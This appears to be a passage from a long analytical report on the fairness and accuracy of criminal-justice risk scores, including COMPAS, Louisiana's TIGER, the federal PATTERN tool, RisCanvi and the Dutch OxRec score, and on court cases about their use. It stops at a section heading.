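In this example, someone in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be given the label as someone in group B who will not reoffend. This happens even though the label means the same thing in both groups, and it doesn't require anyone to be prejudiced.

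A designer could lower group A's false positive rate to 17 per cent, but only by changing another measure. If the high-risk label must still be correct 60 per cent of the time, the tool will miss 74 per cent of the reoffenders in group A instead of 40 per cent. If the tool must still miss only 40 per cent, the label will have to be correct 78 per cent of the time in group A, so it will indicate a higher chance of reoffending there than in the other group. This second option also requires a tool that predicts better for group A than the original did.

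By the same formula, the false positive rates in Broward County would have been about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants if both groups had had the PPV and FNR that ProPublica found for all defendants together. The actual rates were 45 and 23 per cent. Roughly three quarters of the gap therefore follows from the difference in recorded base rates, and the rest from differences in PPV and FNR.

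Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, which first appeared in 2016. Their result is about scores expressed as probabilities rather than high and low labels. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
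- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all of these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. The core of the reasoning is short. If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate *p*. If *x* is the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do, then

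*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which means that *x* / (1 − *y*) = *p* / (1 − *p*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless the score is perfect, giving 1 to everyone who reoffends and 0 to everyone else. Kleinberg and his colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

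Chouldechova's formula has slightly different exceptions. The conflict disappears if the two groups have equal base rates, or if the high-risk label is never wrong, which makes the false positive rate zero for both groups. No recidivism tool is anywhere near that accurate.

The same conflict arises with models other than COMPAS. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four kinds of model on data from the US National Institute of Justice. By several definitions of fairness, the models were biased against Black people, while by others they showed no bias or a bias against white people. An auditor's choice of definition can therefore largely determine whether a model is found to be biased, and against whom.

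### Which equality matters

The mathematics shows that a score like COMPAS cannot meet every fairness criterion at once, but it does not determine which one to give up. In a 2021 article, *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that unequal error rates need not be unfair. He used an example of people who toss weighted coins, and a version with simple numbers follows.

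A room holds 100 people, each with a coin. For 80 of them, the coin has a 75 per cent chance of landing heads, and for the other 20, a 25 per cent chance. In a second room the numbers are reversed. A forecaster who knows the exact weight of every coin predicts heads for the coins that favour heads and tails for the rest, ignoring which room anyone is in. On average, 35 people in the first room throw tails, and the forecaster wrongly predicted heads for 20 of them, or 57 per cent. In the second room the figure is 5 out of 65, or 8 per cent. Yet the forecaster does not seem to have wronged anyone.

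The example is persuasive about coins, but a defendant's chance of rearrest is different because it depends partly on where the police patrol and on whether anyone will hire him. COMPAS also sorts people into groups with similar questionnaire answers rather than measuring each person's true chance. Still, Hedden's argument shows that a gap in false positive rates is a reason to look for the cause, but does not by itself prove discrimination.

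Deborah Hellman, an American law professor, defends the use of error rates to measure fairness in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that equal predictive value concerns what a judge ought to believe about a defendant, while the balance of errors relates more closely to what the judge ought to do. A well-founded belief can still be a poor reason for locking someone up. This distinction allows both sides to be partly right, because a court needs a score that means the same thing for everyone but should also ask who is harmed by the mistakes when it acts on the score.

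The answer then depends on what a high score leads to. If it leads to a place on a drug treatment programme, a false positive may waste some money and time, and a false negative may deprive someone of help. If it leads to months in jail before trial, a false positive is a serious harm. The same gap in error rates could therefore be tolerable when assigning treatment but not when deciding on jail.

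Courts could equalise the false positive rates by using a higher cut-off for Black defendants. They would then release some Black defendants while holding white defendants with the same score, which would be hard to justify to the white defendants and probably illegal in the United States. Many victims of the additional crimes might also be Black, since offenders often live near their victims.

A higher cut-off for everyone is easier to justify, although it misses more reoffenders. But it may make the comparison between groups look worse. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled, instead of twice as likely. Judged by that ratio alone, the higher cut-off is worse, even though it labels fewer people of both races as high risk.

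High scores also meant different things for men and women. In Broward County, 61.2 per cent of the men and 47.5 per cent of the women with high scores reoffended within two years. By Northpointe's own standard, that a score should mean the same thing for every group, the score was unfair to women. Northpointe offers a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

### What a record of arrests leaves out

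In all these figures, a new arrest counts as a new crime. But the police never learn of many crimes, and they arrest some innocent people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, collect evidence that these errors do not affect everyone equally, which makes them more serious. According to one estimate they cite, Black people make up 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users in the United States but 29 per cent of people arrested for drug offences.

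This weakens Northpointe's defence most. Suppose that the police arrest 60 per cent of Black people who reoffend and 40 per cent of white people who do, and never arrest anyone by mistake. If 30 per cent of the people in each group with a score of 5 are arrested again, the score is perfectly calibrated for arrests. But 50 per cent of the Black people with that score have reoffended, compared with 75 per cent of the white people. A judge who reads the score as a measure of danger would treat the Black defendants too harshly. As Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put it, COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending, though not as a measure of rearrest.

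ProPublica's figures depend on the same records. Some of the white defendants it counted as false positives may have committed crimes that nobody detected, and some of the Black defendants it counted as correctly labelled may have been wrongly arrested. Either error would make the true gap wider than the reported one. Undetected crimes by Black defendants would make it narrower, so nobody can tell from court records how large the true gap is.

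The records also affect the mathematical result. If Black and white defendants really reoffended at the same rate, a score could in principle be calibrated and have equal error rates when measured against actual crimes. But designers and researchers would need to know who had committed crimes to build or check such a score.

Removing race from the questionnaire doesn't solve the problem, because facts such as unemployment or a home address can carry some of the same information. Critics have also raised this objection to OxRec, a score that Dutch probation officers use.

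Designers could instead predict only arrests for violent crime, where a victim often calls the police and officers have less choice about whom to pursue. This is also closer to what a judge deciding on release wants to know, since ProPublica's count of new offences included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. The drawback is that violent crime is rarer. In ProPublica's sample for the violence score, 652 of 4,020 people were arrested for a violent offence within two years. Of the people COMPAS had marked as likely to commit a violent crime, only 20 per cent were arrested for one within two years.

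### The argument that fairness costs less than it seems

Many researchers hold that making a risk score fairer reduces public safety. They reason that adding a fairness rule to a model that is already as accurate as possible can only make it less accurate, so courts that rely on it will release more people who go on to offend. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this reasoning relies too heavily on arrest records. A model that becomes worse at predicting biased arrests may predict crime as well as before, or even better.

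They also cite research on "model multiplicity", the finding that designers can usually build many models that are equally accurate overall but differ in how they treat groups. If so, a company that sells a model with large racial disparities may not have looked for a better one.

To test the idea, they trained models on COMPAS data and compared an ordinary model with one that had to rate equal shares of Black people and other people low risk. They checked both models' ratings against records of who had reoffended. By their counts, the ordinary model rated 218 of 621 Black people and 82 of 623 others high risk. The adjusted model rated 14 Black people and 9 others high risk.

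That result weakens their case because the adjusted model achieved equality by rating hardly anyone high risk. Of the 441 people who reoffended, it rated 421 as low risk, compared with 231 for the ordinary model. A court might decide to release nearly everybody, which would treat the groups equally, but it would not need a risk score to do that. The figures do not show that a risk score can be made fair without a trade-off.

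Their second experiment supports their argument better, although they give it less attention. In it, they aimed for similar error rates instead of equal shares of low ratings. Among people who did not reoffend, the share wrongly rated high risk fell from 27 to 8 per cent for Black people and from 10 to 3 per cent for others. This narrowed the gap from 17 percentage points to 5, while overall accuracy fell only from about 77 to 76 per cent.

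The adjusted model reduced the number of people wrongly rated high risk from 141 to 39, but it increased the number of reoffenders rated low risk from 151 to 261. Many people would accept that tradeoff if a high-risk label leads to jail and most of the new offences are minor, but they might not if the offences are violent. The data do not separate minor offences from violent ones.

The paper's estimate of the effect of race is harder to accept. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that being Black raises a person's score by 12 to 19 per cent compared with an otherwise similar person. They say they accounted for criminal history, but the variables they list include no measure of it, and it is one of the main things COMPAS considers. Some of the difference they attribute to race may therefore come from differences in people's records, as Northpointe's defenders argue.

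They also report that an ordinary model amplifies the bias in its data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. But the model learned from COMPAS's scores, not from the data Northpointe used to build COMPAS. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of what can happen when one model imitates another than of what COMPAS itself did with arrest records.

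These objections don't refute their basic point that nobody should count a loss of accuracy in predicting arrests as an equal loss of public safety. But that point doesn't establish how large the correction for bias in the arrest data should be, and they concede that a fairness rule could correct too much or too little. Their suggestion that designers leave out drug arrests is more promising, because it removes some of the worst data instead of adjusting for an unknown amount of bias.

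### Whether a simpler method predicts as well

The dispute would matter less if COMPAS were so accurate that courts could hardly do without it. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared its predictions with those of people recruited online who had no particular knowledge of criminal justice. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The descriptions included the defendant's age, sex, current charge and previous record, but not race.

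In Dressel and Farid's study, the average participant was right about 62 per cent of the time. The majority view of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. As Chouldechova's formula would lead one to expect, the majority also made more false positives with Black defendants than with white ones, although nobody had told the participants the defendants' race.

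Dressel and Farid then built a model from only two facts, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right about 67 per cent of the time. Adding more facts or using a more complicated model did not improve accuracy.

The company's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs to predict reoffending, and that they had no independent sample on which to validate their model. The correction about inputs is fair, but it doesn't help the company much, since it makes it less surprising that a very short formula performs well. The objection about validation is stronger, because a model usually does best where it was trained. The two-factor model was trained and tested on different defendants from Broward County, whereas Northpointe had not built COMPAS for that county in particular.

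*The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), by Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem, raised a different problem. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, which judges almost never learn so quickly. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results under similar conditions. When they withheld the feedback or gave people more information about each defendant, as a real case file would, statistical models generally did better than people. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that a judge predicts as well as COMPAS, though it is much better evidence that a simple formula does.

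*Safe to Hire* (Chase, Bushway and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a far larger group. It describes a model built to help employers judge applicants with criminal records, using data from seven American states between 1992 and 2021. According to a RAND commentary, the study followed nearly 9.5 million people with convictions, and three facts accounted for nearly all of the model's predictive power: the number of previous convictions, the time since the last one and the person's current age, with the type of crime adding almost nothing.

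The model scored 0.70 one year after the last offence and 0.64 after five years, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. No model the researchers tried predicted well after ten years. On the same scale, ProPublica found 0.66 for the ten COMPAS scores, and Northpointe had cited a rule of thumb that 0.70 or more is satisfactory. These figures do not show which tool predicts better, because the hiring study predicted new convictions among job seekers, while ProPublica counted new arrests among defendants. Time since the last conviction is also less useful in a bail court, where everyone has just been arrested.

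A short formula can still be unfair. Previous convictions reflect past policing just as new arrests do, and Chase and colleagues say that challenges remain with fairness and with using their model in practice. But RAND reports that the model cleared Black men for work at 98 per cent of the rate for white women, whereas the figure was 74 to 78 per cent under a rule that rejects anyone with a felony in the past ten years. A defendant can also check a formula that uses three facts by hand, which makes it harder to justify keeping a longer one secret.

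### State v. Loomis

A Wisconsin man named Eric Loomis challenged the secrecy of COMPAS in court. In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on every scale. The judge mentioned the scores when he refused probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

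Loomis argued that the judge's use of COMPAS denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedure. Defendants in Wisconsin have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis could not check his score's accuracy because Northpointe would not reveal how COMPAS weighed his answers. He also had a right to an individualized sentence, but the score described how a group of people with similar characteristics had behaved. Finally, he objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

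The state Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. It noted that he could see the answers and records the score was based on and correct any mistakes in them. It accepted that using sex made the predictions more accurate, which is plausible because men and women in Broward County reoffended at different rates. It also found that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year.

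The answer on secrecy is only half convincing, because Loomis could correct a wrong number of arrests but could not argue that the formula gave arrests too much weight, or show that a small change in his answers would have made him a medium risk. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that courts too often defer to software and deny defendants access to its source code. Northpointe's commercial interest in its formula is a weak reason for withholding it from a man facing prison, particularly if two or three public facts predict reoffending about as well.

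The objection to group-based prediction is too broad if it applies to every use of statistics. A judge who thinks that a young man with five convictions will probably offend again is also relying on what similar people have done, only less systematically. The objection is stronger when it is about punishment. Many people believe that a sentence should depend on what the offender did, and any time a COMPAS score adds to a sentence is for what other people did after their release. This objection would apply even if the formula were perfectly accurate and open.

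The court met these worries partway by limiting how judges may use the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must also warn the judge of the following points:

- The company does not disclose how it calculates the score.
- The score relies on group data and cannot identify a particular person as high risk.
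- The score compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Its designers meant it for decisions about treatment and supervision after sentencing.

The warnings are accurate, but a judge can't learn from them how much to discount a score of 8. Only experimental trials can show whether scores change judges' decisions. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

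The limits on use are also less clear than they look. The court allowed judges to consult the score when deciding whether a low-risk offender who would otherwise go to prison could safely stay out. Suppose two men commit the same crime and a judge spares one prison because of his low score. When the other man goes to prison, the judge can truthfully say that his high score was not the reason, even though a low score would have kept him out.

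## Prison scores that decide eligibility in Louisiana and the US federal system

A 2024 law turned Louisiana's risk score from advice for the parole board into a condition for appearing before it. As a result, many prisoners with a disqualifying score never reach anyone who could consider other reasons. In Wisconsin, judges must at least give reasons for a sentence that do not depend on a risk score.

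### TIGER and the parole law

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. According to a 2025 investigation by ProPublica and Verite News, the state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed the score about a decade ago with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said the aim was to give the people most likely to reoffend plenty of services, such as addiction counselling, therapy and job training. If the score overestimated a prisoner's risk, he might take some classes he didn't need.

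The parole board began using TIGER in 2018 as one factor among many. The law that Governor Jeff Landry signed in March 2024 limits parole eligibility to prisoners rated low risk. The rule applies to people already in prison, because Louisiana abolished parole for nearly all crimes committed after 1 August that year. About 13,000 people, almost half of the state's prisoners, are rated moderate or high risk, although some were ineligible for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar large parts of its prison population from parole.

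Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. His daughter had prepared a room for him in her home. Two months before his parole hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Earlier parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and Alexander had violated parole after a 1994 conviction by drinking and staying out past curfew.

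Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record when he went before the board in 2021. The warden praised his work on his addictions, one board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober and working full time as a truck driver, and he had not violated his parole. His case shows that a hearing can bring out information the score omits, though one success doesn't prove that the board usually judges well.

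A rating describes a group, so if 40 in 100 people with a certain rating will reoffend, automatically barring everyone with that rating from parole also keeps the other 60 in prison. A parole board would make mistakes too, but it could at least try to tell who would reoffend and who wouldn't. The cut-off between low and moderate also matters far more than it did when TIGER helped decide who needed classes.

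### Facts that a prisoner cannot change

Criminologists call a risk factor static if it is fixed and dynamic if it can change. Most of TIGER's factors are static, including the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and previous parole revocations. None of TIGER's factors covers what a person has done in prison to rehabilitate himself, so two men with identical pasts get the same score even if one spends ten years in classes and the other spends them fighting. Alexander said officials told him there was nothing he could do to change his score.

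Static factors can still predict reoffending. Research suggests that short formulas based mainly on age and previous convictions do so about as well as longer questionnaires. TIGER may therefore be accurate, and the main objection to it is that the law requires something a prisoner can't supply. The state can reasonably hold a man's past against him at sentencing, but it is harder to justify offering him parole as a reward for reform and then deciding his eligibility by facts that reform can't affect.

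The law may also weaken prisoners' incentive to behave. Alexander said prisoners had lost hope and turned to drugs and violence. That is one man's account, but it is plausible because prison officials elsewhere rely on the prospect of release to keep order.

Some of the facts that prisoners cannot change also reflect poverty or policing. Megan Stevenson, an economist and criminal justice professor at the University of Virginia, told ProPublica that counting past employment in effect makes poor people less eligible for parole than wealthier people. She added that counting drug convictions is more likely to hurt Black people, because police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily. Black people make up nearly two thirds of Louisiana's prisoners.

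A score based on the past can help people whose pasts look favourable. Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years partly because of his low TIGER score, according to Louisiana State University, whose researchers helped build the tool. At the time, the score was one consideration among several, and a high score did not automatically bar release.

State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, defended it as a way to make parole more efficient. He said unrealistic applications were crowding out the most deserving prisoners. But the board heard 40 per cent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016, according to its own reports. Even with a backlog, the board could have served McMath's purpose by using TIGER to decide the order of hearings, without cancelling any.

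The other defence is public safety. Landry argued that early release lets unreformed criminals commit more crimes, and the board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said his reforms would make the public safer. Yet 40.3 per cent of people who served their full sentences reoffended within five years, compared with 22.2 per cent of those released on parole, according to state figures that ProPublica cites. The difference suggests that the board was choosing reasonably well before the law removed most of its discretion. It doesn't prove that parole prevents crime, because a board that does its job will choose people who are less likely to reoffend. Prison prevents someone from committing crimes outside while he is there, but Alexander's sentence will end in five years whatever his score.

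Releases on parole fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. The score is only part of the reason, since the law also requires a unanimous vote and a longer clean disciplinary record. At least 70 hearings were cancelled between August and mid-December 2024 because of prisoners' scores. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the law may be unconstitutional because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, and a state cannot make a sentence harsher after the crime.

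### PATTERN and the points a prisoner can earn

A prisoner's risk category also has consequences in the US federal system, but prisoners have some ways to change it. Congress required a risk tool in the First Step Act of 2018, and the Justice Department produced the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, or PATTERN. Men and women each have two scales, a general one for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending. The Justice Department's research agency publishes the points for each item, so anyone can work out a score by hand. The table groups the items on the men's general scale.

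| Items | Points | Can the prisoner change them? |
|---|---|---|
| Current age | 0 (over 60) to 35 (under 26) | Only by growing older |
| Criminal history | 0 to 40 | No |
| Type of offence, past violence and escapes | 0 to 23 | Partly, as past incidents grow older |
| Misconduct in prison and refusal to meet financial obligations | 0 to 11 | Yes |
| Courses, work training, education and drug treatment | −22 to 0 | Mostly |

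Men with up to 5 points are minimum risk, those with 6 to 39 low, those with 40 to 54 medium, and those with 55 or more high. The violence scale has its own cut-offs, and a prisoner's overall category is the higher of the two.

Prisoners whose offences do not disqualify them can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they take part in approved programmes. Those at minimum or low risk earn 15 days if their risk does not rise over two consecutive assessments. Prisoners can use credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement sooner, or to begin supervised release early. A year of programmes therefore earns a medium-risk prisoner about 120 days of credit and a low-risk prisoner about 180.

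An invented example shows how much a prisoner can lower his score through effort. A 28-year-old man gets 28 points for his age and 32 for his criminal history, and his total of 60 makes him high risk. If he completes 11 courses, two work programmes, a high school diploma and residential drug treatment, his score falls by 20 points to 40, which is medium risk and one point above the low-risk range. When he turns 30, he loses another 7 points and becomes low risk. On the violence scale, he would already have been low risk after finishing the programmes.

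A prisoner can improve his score by completing courses, but three courses take off only 6 points, while a birthday that moves him into an older age band takes off 7. Some people also start with too many points for criminal history to offset through any amount of work. That may be accurate, but it means that two men who put in the same effort can earn credits at different rates because of what they did years earlier.

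The credits are only useful if officials apply them. *Earned, Not Applied* (2026), an article on the federal prison news site BOP Reform, cites a Government Accountability Office finding that the Bureau of Prisons had not applied all the credits earned by 21,190 of the 29,934 people who became eligible to use them towards a move out of prison between March and December 2024. The bureau has since widened the scheme. National Herald's *US expands prison time credits, opening door to earlier release for thousands* describes a rule, effective from 30 September 2026, that lets prisoners start earning credits when their term begins instead of when they reach their assigned prison.

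On 2 November 2026, the US Supreme Court heard Maxwell v. Dinis, which will decide whether prisoners can seek judicial review when officials wrongly deny them credits they have earned (Newland, 2026, *Justices Must Untangle Habeas Issues In First Step Act Case*).

### Mistakes in the points

The First Step Act requires a public review of PATTERN every year, and the first one found that officials had been using a faulty version. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) notes that earlier official reports gave the wrong points for three items and the wrong cut-off between minimum and low risk.

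The developers had also defined some variables wrongly when calculating the weights. They counted participation in a programme as completion, and treated each day of work in the federal prison industry as a separate completed programme. Prisoners who finished both residential and non-residential drug treatment got credit only for the non-residential kind, which is worth less.

When consultants corrected the variables and recalculated the weights, 37 of the 60 weights changed. They compared the two versions on everyone in federal custody on 28 November 2020. About one prisoner in ten moved to a different risk category, and 5,130 men moved between low and medium risk, a distinction that affects credits and early release. Of these men, 2,793 moved from medium to low under the corrected version, and 2,337 moved from low to medium.

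The institute said the bureau would immediately rescore anyone the scoring errors might have affected. The department then rebuilt the tool, and the bureau formally adopted the new version in April 2022. A summary by the National Institute of Corrections gives AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for the new version.

These errors barely show in the usual measures of accuracy, since the faulty version had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79. A good AUC is therefore weak evidence that each prisoner has the right score. The mistakes came to light because the law required outsiders to check the data and code, and the published points let prisoners check their own totals. Both safeguards would be easy for other scoring systems to adopt.

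### How PATTERN performs for different groups

The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), calculated scores for 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019 and followed them for three years. General recidivism meant any return to federal custody or any new arrest, excluding most traffic offences. On the last assessment before release, the general scales had an AUC of 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women, and the violence scales had an AUC of 0.770 for men and 0.745 for women.

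Among men, 9.6 per cent of those rated minimum risk reoffended, compared with 31.4 per cent at low risk, 58.9 per cent at medium and 77.5 per cent at high. The categories clearly separate groups, but about four in ten medium-risk men did not reoffend. Violence was harder to predict. Only 32 per cent of the men rated medium or high risk on the violence scale were arrested for a violent offence.

The review also gives evidence on whether a score should count what people do in prison. Scores from the last assessment predicted men's general recidivism better than scores from the first (AUC 0.775 versus 0.739). Men who moved to a lower risk category reoffended less often (35.5 per cent) than those who stayed in the same category (47.4 per cent) or moved to a higher one (64.8 per cent). Ageing accounted for about a third of the average fall in men's general scores, so most of the fall came from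 other items.

The men who finish courses may be the ones who had already decided to change, so this result doesn't prove that the courses made anyone safer. But a parole board needs to know who has changed, whatever the cause. The result therefore suggests that a tool like TIGER, which ignores conduct in prison, discards useful information as well as discouraging good conduct.

The institute is most concerned about PATTERN's racial disparities. The table shows results for men on the general scale, with medium or high risk counted as a positive prediction. The second column compares men with the same score.

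| | Reoffending compared with white men, in percentage points | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | – | 19% | 37% | 72% |
| Black | 6.6 lower | 41% | 23% | 66% |
| Hispanic | 4.3 lower | 23% | 39% | 66% |
| Asian | 9.3 lower | 12% | 37% | 67% |
| Native American | 12.5 higher | 41% | 25% | 83% |

The scale overpredicts risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian men compared with white men, and underpredicts it for Native American men. The pattern for women is similar, and the scale overpredicts risk for Black women by 7.9 points.

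COMPAS's defenders could say that a high label meant about the same for Black and white defendants, even though the error rates differed. PATTERN's general scale does not have that defence. Among men who did not reoffend, Black men were more than twice as likely as white men to have a medium or high rating, and the rating was also less reliable for Black men. The mathematical conflict between fairness measures explains why a tool can't equalise them all, but not why it would do worse for Black men on both error rates and reliability.

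The violence scale errs in the opposite direction, with Black men 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for violence. A single adjustment to every Black prisoner's rating would therefore fix one scale and worsen the other. The institute hopes to use reconviction data instead of arrests, which might remove some of the disparity, but in 2024 it didn't know when the data would be available.

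These results also come from people who left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020. They show how well the formula would have predicted reoffending, but not how the credits that depend on its scores affected anyone's later conduct.

### Equally accurate models and different verdicts

Even a tool with no coding errors may give a person a rating that an equally accurate tool would not. Suppose two models each misjudge 30 of the same 100 people. If they misjudge the same 30, they agree about everybody, but if their errors don't overlap, they disagree about 60 people. Such disagreement is the troubling side of model multiplicity, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used to argue that companies could find fairer models.

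Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often model multiplicity changes an individual's result. They used records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 to study RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi combines 20 static and 23 dynamic factors, and its outcome is a return to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release.

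The researchers built 78 simple points-based models that had similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. They also constrained the models so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a score. They then tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019. For each person, they calculated the chance that two models picked at random would agree. If *K* is the number of models and *m* the number that predict reoffending, that chance is

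[*m*(*m* − 1) + (*K* − *m*)(*K* − *m* − 1)] / [*K*(*K* − 1)].

On average, two models agreed on 91 per cent of people. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70 per cent of people, and the other 30 per cent or so, roughly 560 people, got mixed verdicts. Two models picked at random must therefore agree about 70 per cent of the time on the people with mixed verdicts, as they would if 64 models gave one verdict and 14 gave the other.

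Three people in ten could have had a different answer from an equally good model, which is quite arbitrary when the category decides whether someone can apply for parole. Singh and Castillo conclude that disagreement between such models is limited, since it could in theory have been much worse and mostly concerns people close to the cut-off. That is a fair reading of the average, and earlier studies of other data, including COMPAS's, often found more disagreement.

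One proposal is to give each person the lowest score that any of the models produces. This follows an old principle of criminal law, that doubt should favour the accused, and means prisoners don't have to find the model that scores them lowest themselves. For the 2019 releases, this method wrongly predicted reoffending for 27.8 per cent of the people who did not return to prison, compared with an average of 43.0 per cent for a single points-based model. It missed 31.1 per cent of those who did return, compared with 17.0 per cent. About 200 fewer people would have been wrongly flagged, and about 80 more reoffenders would have been missed.

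Singh and Castillo limit their argument to punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the person scored. Even there, the policy's effect depends on how many models its designers build, because adding a model can lower a person's minimum score but never raise it. With enough models, hardly anybody would be classified as high risk. Officials would need to fix the set of models in advance and explain why each belongs in it.

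A more modest rule would prevent a score from automatically excluding a person when comparable models disagree about them. That person would get a hearing, where a board could consider facts that none of the models include. In Catalonia, professionals can already overrule RisCanvi, but that doesn't always protect the prisoner. Singh and Castillo mention reports of prosecutors citing the original high score to oppose parole after staff had lowered it and explained why.

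### The duty to check

Prisoners cannot run validation studies of the tools used to assess them. In Ewert v. Canada (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered who is responsible for running them. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected that the federal prison service had assessed him with five psychological and risk tools that nobody had shown to be accurate for Indigenous people. The service had known of such concerns since 2000.

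The court ruled that the service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. It did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's claims under Canada's constitution. The ruling rightly places the burden of investigating on the service, which had the records and money to do it, rather than on Ewert, who had neither.

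The court declared only that the service had failed in its duty. It did not free Ewert or ban the tools. In 2022 Canada's auditor general found that the service still placed disproportionate numbers of Indigenous and Black prisoners in maximum security, using a different rating scale that staff frequently overrode.

PATTERN's annual reviews are close to what the Canadian court demanded, and they show two limits of checking. First, small groups may provide too little evidence. The 2024 review included 96 Asian women, only one of whom was arrested for a violent offence, so it provided almost no evidence of how well the violence scale works for them. Second, an agency can find a fault every year without fixing it. The National Institute of Justice reports that overprediction for Black women grew from 6.9 to 7.9 points between one year's releases and the next, although the First Step Act requires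 the department to reduce such disparities as far as possible.

### Michigan's security levels

Michigan plans to start piloting an AI tool on 1 December 2026 that will estimate each prisoner's potential for violence and assign a security level, according to FOX 2's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence*. Recidiviz, a nonprofit whose technology 19 states use, developed the tool. Prisoners at level 1 have the most freedom of movement and prepare for release, while those at level 5 are closely supervised and have the least freedom of movement.

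The system will update its assessments in real time instead of on a schedule. That could help a prisoner whose behaviour improves, as he would not have to wait months for a review. But his level may affect the evidence. Close supervision at level 5 could prevent violence, or lead officers to record incidents they would have missed at level 1. Either effect would make it harder to tell whether the original prediction was right.

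The Michigan Department of Corrections says that the system will improve its predictions of violence by 30 per cent. FOX 2 gives no measure, comparison or test data for this figure, so it could mean very different things. If the old method identified 20 of every 100 prisoners who went on to be violent, a 30 per cent improvement could mean identifying 26. It could also mean that the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.78, which would be a large gain, or only to 0.63, which is 30 per cent further above the chance level of 0.50 but would be hardly noticeable in practice.

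To support the claim of a 30 per cent improvement in prediction, the department would have to publish the measure it used, the old method's result on the same prisoners, and the number of people each method wrongly rated as violent. It would also have to give the results by race and show that it tested the system on prisoners whose records were not used to build it. The false positive rate would matter most to a prisoner sent to level 5, and that rate could stay the same or even rise despite such an improvement.

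## OxRec and the Dutch inspection of a probation algorithm

Even excellent test results would not protect Michigan's prisoners if the software calculated their scores wrongly. This happened in the Netherlands, where probation officers use a score called OxRec. Its formula was available in a scientific journal, and its developers had tested it on Dutch offenders. But the officers' software had miscalculated it since 2018, and government inspectors discovered the mistake only when they read the program code in 2025.

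The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security published its findings on 12 February 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, its first investigation of algorithms. OxRec had already caused a public dispute in 2020, when a law professor warned that it might lead to ethnic profiling. That dispute was about which facts the score should use, and it could have gone on for years without anyone discovering that the software miscalculated the score.

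### From Swedish prisons to Dutch courts

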